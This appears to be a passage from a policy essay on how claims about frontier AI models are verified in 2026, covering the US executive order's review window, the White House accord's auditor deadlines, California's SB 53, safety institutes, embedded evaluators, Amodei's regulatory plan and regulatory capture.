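Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. They can also give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", who get it early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order explicitly creates no licensing or approval requirement. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some people in the industry wanted only 14. Thirty days is enough for a round of tests, but METR's investigation at Anthropic, which dealt with a different question, took 11 weeks.

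The law firm Jones Walker points out that the 30-day window depends on release to trusted partners, not to the public, and that the order doesn't define who those partners are. A developer therefore has a good deal of control over whether and when the period starts. Jones Walker also expects that the companies most likely to volunteer will be those that already test their models carefully, which would make much of the government's work redundant.

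A government tester may know about threats that a company doesn't, and voluntary schemes can become hard to refuse. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns companies that the review windows and the partner scheme could become expected practice. Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) reports that by early August the White House had a testing framework to review with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. None of this would help someone find out how well a model reasons, except about computer security.

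### An accord with deadlines

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

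The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed some in early December, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the schedule:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
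- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the standards have to be in place. That could work well if the auditors help expose gaps in a company's draft standards. But the standards are internal to each company, so auditors at different companies may check for different things. Two companies could then both receive favourable reports without being equally careful.

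Stan also notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The public would learn little from the result without knowing what access the auditor had, what standard it used and any important findings the company removed. The schedule concerns model safety, so the auditor would also need a wider assignment to verify reasoning scores.

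### California's disclosure law and its audit proposals

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of those risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require any outside involvement, so a developer could comply by reporting that there was none. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and adding a similar ban on false statements about test scores would be a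 fairly small change.

Mandatory audits were still a goal in October 2026. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want them, and that lawmakers are still learning about the evaluators' job and its pitfalls. Those pitfalls include the conflicts of interest and loss of access that Bak-Coleman described. An audit law that did not address these problems would give evaluators more work without making them more independent.

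### Four answers to who should verify

A government institute can work with secret information about threats, and it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests. Eleven jurisdictions have created AI safety institutes or similar bodies, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The article gives its authors' views, not the OECD's official position. The American body has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Microsoft.

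But a government can change its institute's purpose. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into what it called a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre. Abdu and Jacobs, writing in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, connect such changes to a wider American plan to lead the world in AI through standards and evaluations. An institute with that mission might still test models honestly, but it would be in an awkward position if a careful test showed that the country's leading model was worse than a Chinese one.

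**Accredited private auditors** could supply more staff and a wider range of expertise. Someone would have to decide who qualifies and remove those who do poor work. In his November 2026 plan, Amodei proposes mandatory testing by government agencies, outside organisations they license, or both. Under the accord, a company can hire an auditor without such a licence.

A licence would mean little if the licensing body never checked an audit. It could repeat a random sample of audits. If it repeats one in ten, an evaluator that has done five seriously faulty audits has a 41% chance of having at least one chosen (1 − 0.9⁵). At one in three, the chance is 87%. The licensing body could also give evaluators a test with known faults, such as wrong answer keys or a badly configured host, and see who finds them. This would measure competence more directly than a list of credentials does.

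**Evaluators placed inside companies** can learn things that neither of these would find by testing a finished model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has begun working with them, and he wants the law to require every frontier company to admit them. That would ease evaluators' fear of losing access, but a company could still try to replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one, so the law would also need to limit who can end an assignment.

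Most detailed plans use **several bodies at once**. The OECD article's roadmap has five steps:

1. Balance standard tests with versions suited to different languages, cultures and uses.
2. Test throughout an AI system's life, in real use as well as in the laboratory.
3. Build a supply of qualified examiners and ways to explain results to different readers, while protecting companies' secrets.
4. Fit the evaluation to the organisation's role. A company that builds a model needs different tests from one that uses it in a product.
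5. Develop the evaluations with industry, government, academia and civil society, drawing on work that safety institutes and standards bodies have already done.

The steps are sensible, but the roadmap leaves the hardest choices open: who makes the final decision when evaluators disagree, and who would pay the examiners. Its best practical argument is that similar evaluations across countries would lower costs, because a developer could run a test once and use the result in several places, even if some countries required it and others did not. This would help small developers in particular. The risk is that a mistake in a shared test would mislead every country that relied on it.

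### What Amodei's plan would require

Amodei's plan, which is more specific about powers, has five parts, as Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A company would assess risks whenever it started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Official or licensed testers would look for dangers related to biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security matters. Embedded evaluators would get "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices. The last two parts would limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the whole industry advances.

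The government could block a release, or even a company's internal training and use of a model, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. Test results would have far more force than they do under the accord. Mistakes would also do more harm, so a company would need a chance to see the evidence and challenge a faulty test.

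None of the five parts is about reasoning, but one would depend on measuring general ability. Amodei suggests a waiting period before a model "with significantly greater capabilities" can help to improve later models. To enforce this, someone has to decide what counts as significantly greater. That could be hard, since reasonable analyses of the speed-up in METR's work at Anthropic gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. A company near a legal limit would have an incentive to prefer the lower figure and to avoid tests on which its model did well.

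Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version with a 14-day wait after training. Congress might consider a stronger law once Democrats take control in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any such law. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate.

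### Would the rules serve the leading companies?

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or its strongest members, bends regulation to its own advantage. Before the June order, Sacks had written more broadly that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*.

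The worry about capture has a sound economic basis. If every developer needed the seven or eight embedded assessors that GovAI's recommendations might imply, at $400,000 a year each, each developer would pay about $3 million a year. That is 0.03% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but 30% for a start-up earning $10 million. Abdu and Jacobs cite earlier cases in which powerful companies favoured complex standards because these made it harder for competitors to enter the market.

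Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But an exemption does not limit large companies' influence over which tests count. OpenAI, for example, asks evaluators to include its Codex software in their tests. If a licensing body turned such a request into a rule, the company that made it could gain an advantage over the others.

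Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious of Amodei, but for nearly the opposite reason. Karpf welcomes regulation and objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow down. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic's support for regulation had led people to accuse it of regulatory capture.

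A proposal can benefit the company that makes it and still be right. The accord that Sacks praised is at least as open to capture as Amodei's plan, because its signatories choose their own auditors and write their own internal standards. An independent licensing body that publishes the reasons for its decisions would better address the concern that leading companies will control the rules than letting those companies oversee themselves. Amodei now says that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects could endanger the public.

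### When a test becomes a substitute for a standard

Abdu and Jacobs are concerned that companies and other groups gain a less visible kind of influence when policymakers treat their AI evaluations as technical standards. A technical standard, in the sense they use, is a way of doing something that experts in the subject develop by consensus. People in other fields usually agree on a standard before testing whether a product meets it, but in AI the evaluation often comes first. A company that builds a fairness test may come to seem like an authority on fairness without having consulted civil rights experts or the people affected.

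The same can happen with reasoning. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that takes sponsorship from AI companies, has described benchmarks as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". It considers efficiency part of intelligence, which is a reasonable view but not the only one. If a government adopted its score as the official measure of AI reasoning, ARC Prize would have settled that disputed question for everyone.

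In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, Amodei said that testing and auditing were much less developed for AI than for aircraft and cars, and asked for money to improve measurement. Abdu and Jacobs interpret this as an argument for delaying regulation and keeping technical experts at the centre. That seems a little unfair, because he wanted the research so that "a testing and auditing regime is actually effective", and his 2026 plan would make testing mandatory. But the difference he described is real. For AI reasoning, people still disagree about what a model should have to do, so an inspector has no agreed requirement to check.

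Their remedy is to settle the standards with subject experts and representatives of the public before designing the evaluations. For a reasoning claim in medicine, that might mean asking doctors and patients which mistakes matter most before anyone writes a test question. They don't think this would remove politics, and they want policymakers to deal with it openly.

The main difficulty with setting standards is speed. FrontierMath's hardest tier was saturated 14 months after launch, and reaching consensus on a standard can easily take longer. A standard could avoid this problem by leaving the test questions to evaluators and regulating the claims developers make. It could require a developer to define the ability, disclose the harness and the number of versions tested, and let someone else repeat the result. Those requirements would still make sense after the benchmark was obsolete. NIST's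 "Zero Draft" project, which the OECD roadmap mentions, is an attempt to speed up the standards process.

### Findings that nobody has to act on

Even an excellent evaluation can have no effect. The June order gives the government no power to stop a release, and the accord sets no legal penalty for a company that an auditor criticises. METR's suggestion that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold did not legally oblige the company to act.

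Publicity may help where the law doesn't. Cohen told Stanton that disclosing errors can change how companies behave and increase the demand for regulation. He also stressed the need for AI expertise that is independent of AI companies. But publicity works only if people can see and understand the findings, and Anthropic's redactions show how easily a company that controls the evidence can prevent that.

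The consequence should also suit the finding. It makes sense for a regulator to be able to block a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but blocking one because its developer exaggerated a maths score would be excessive. A proportionate rule would make the developer correct the score everywhere it had used it, including in material for investors, and tell customers who had bought the model because of that score. Government buyers could impose much of this by contract without a new law.
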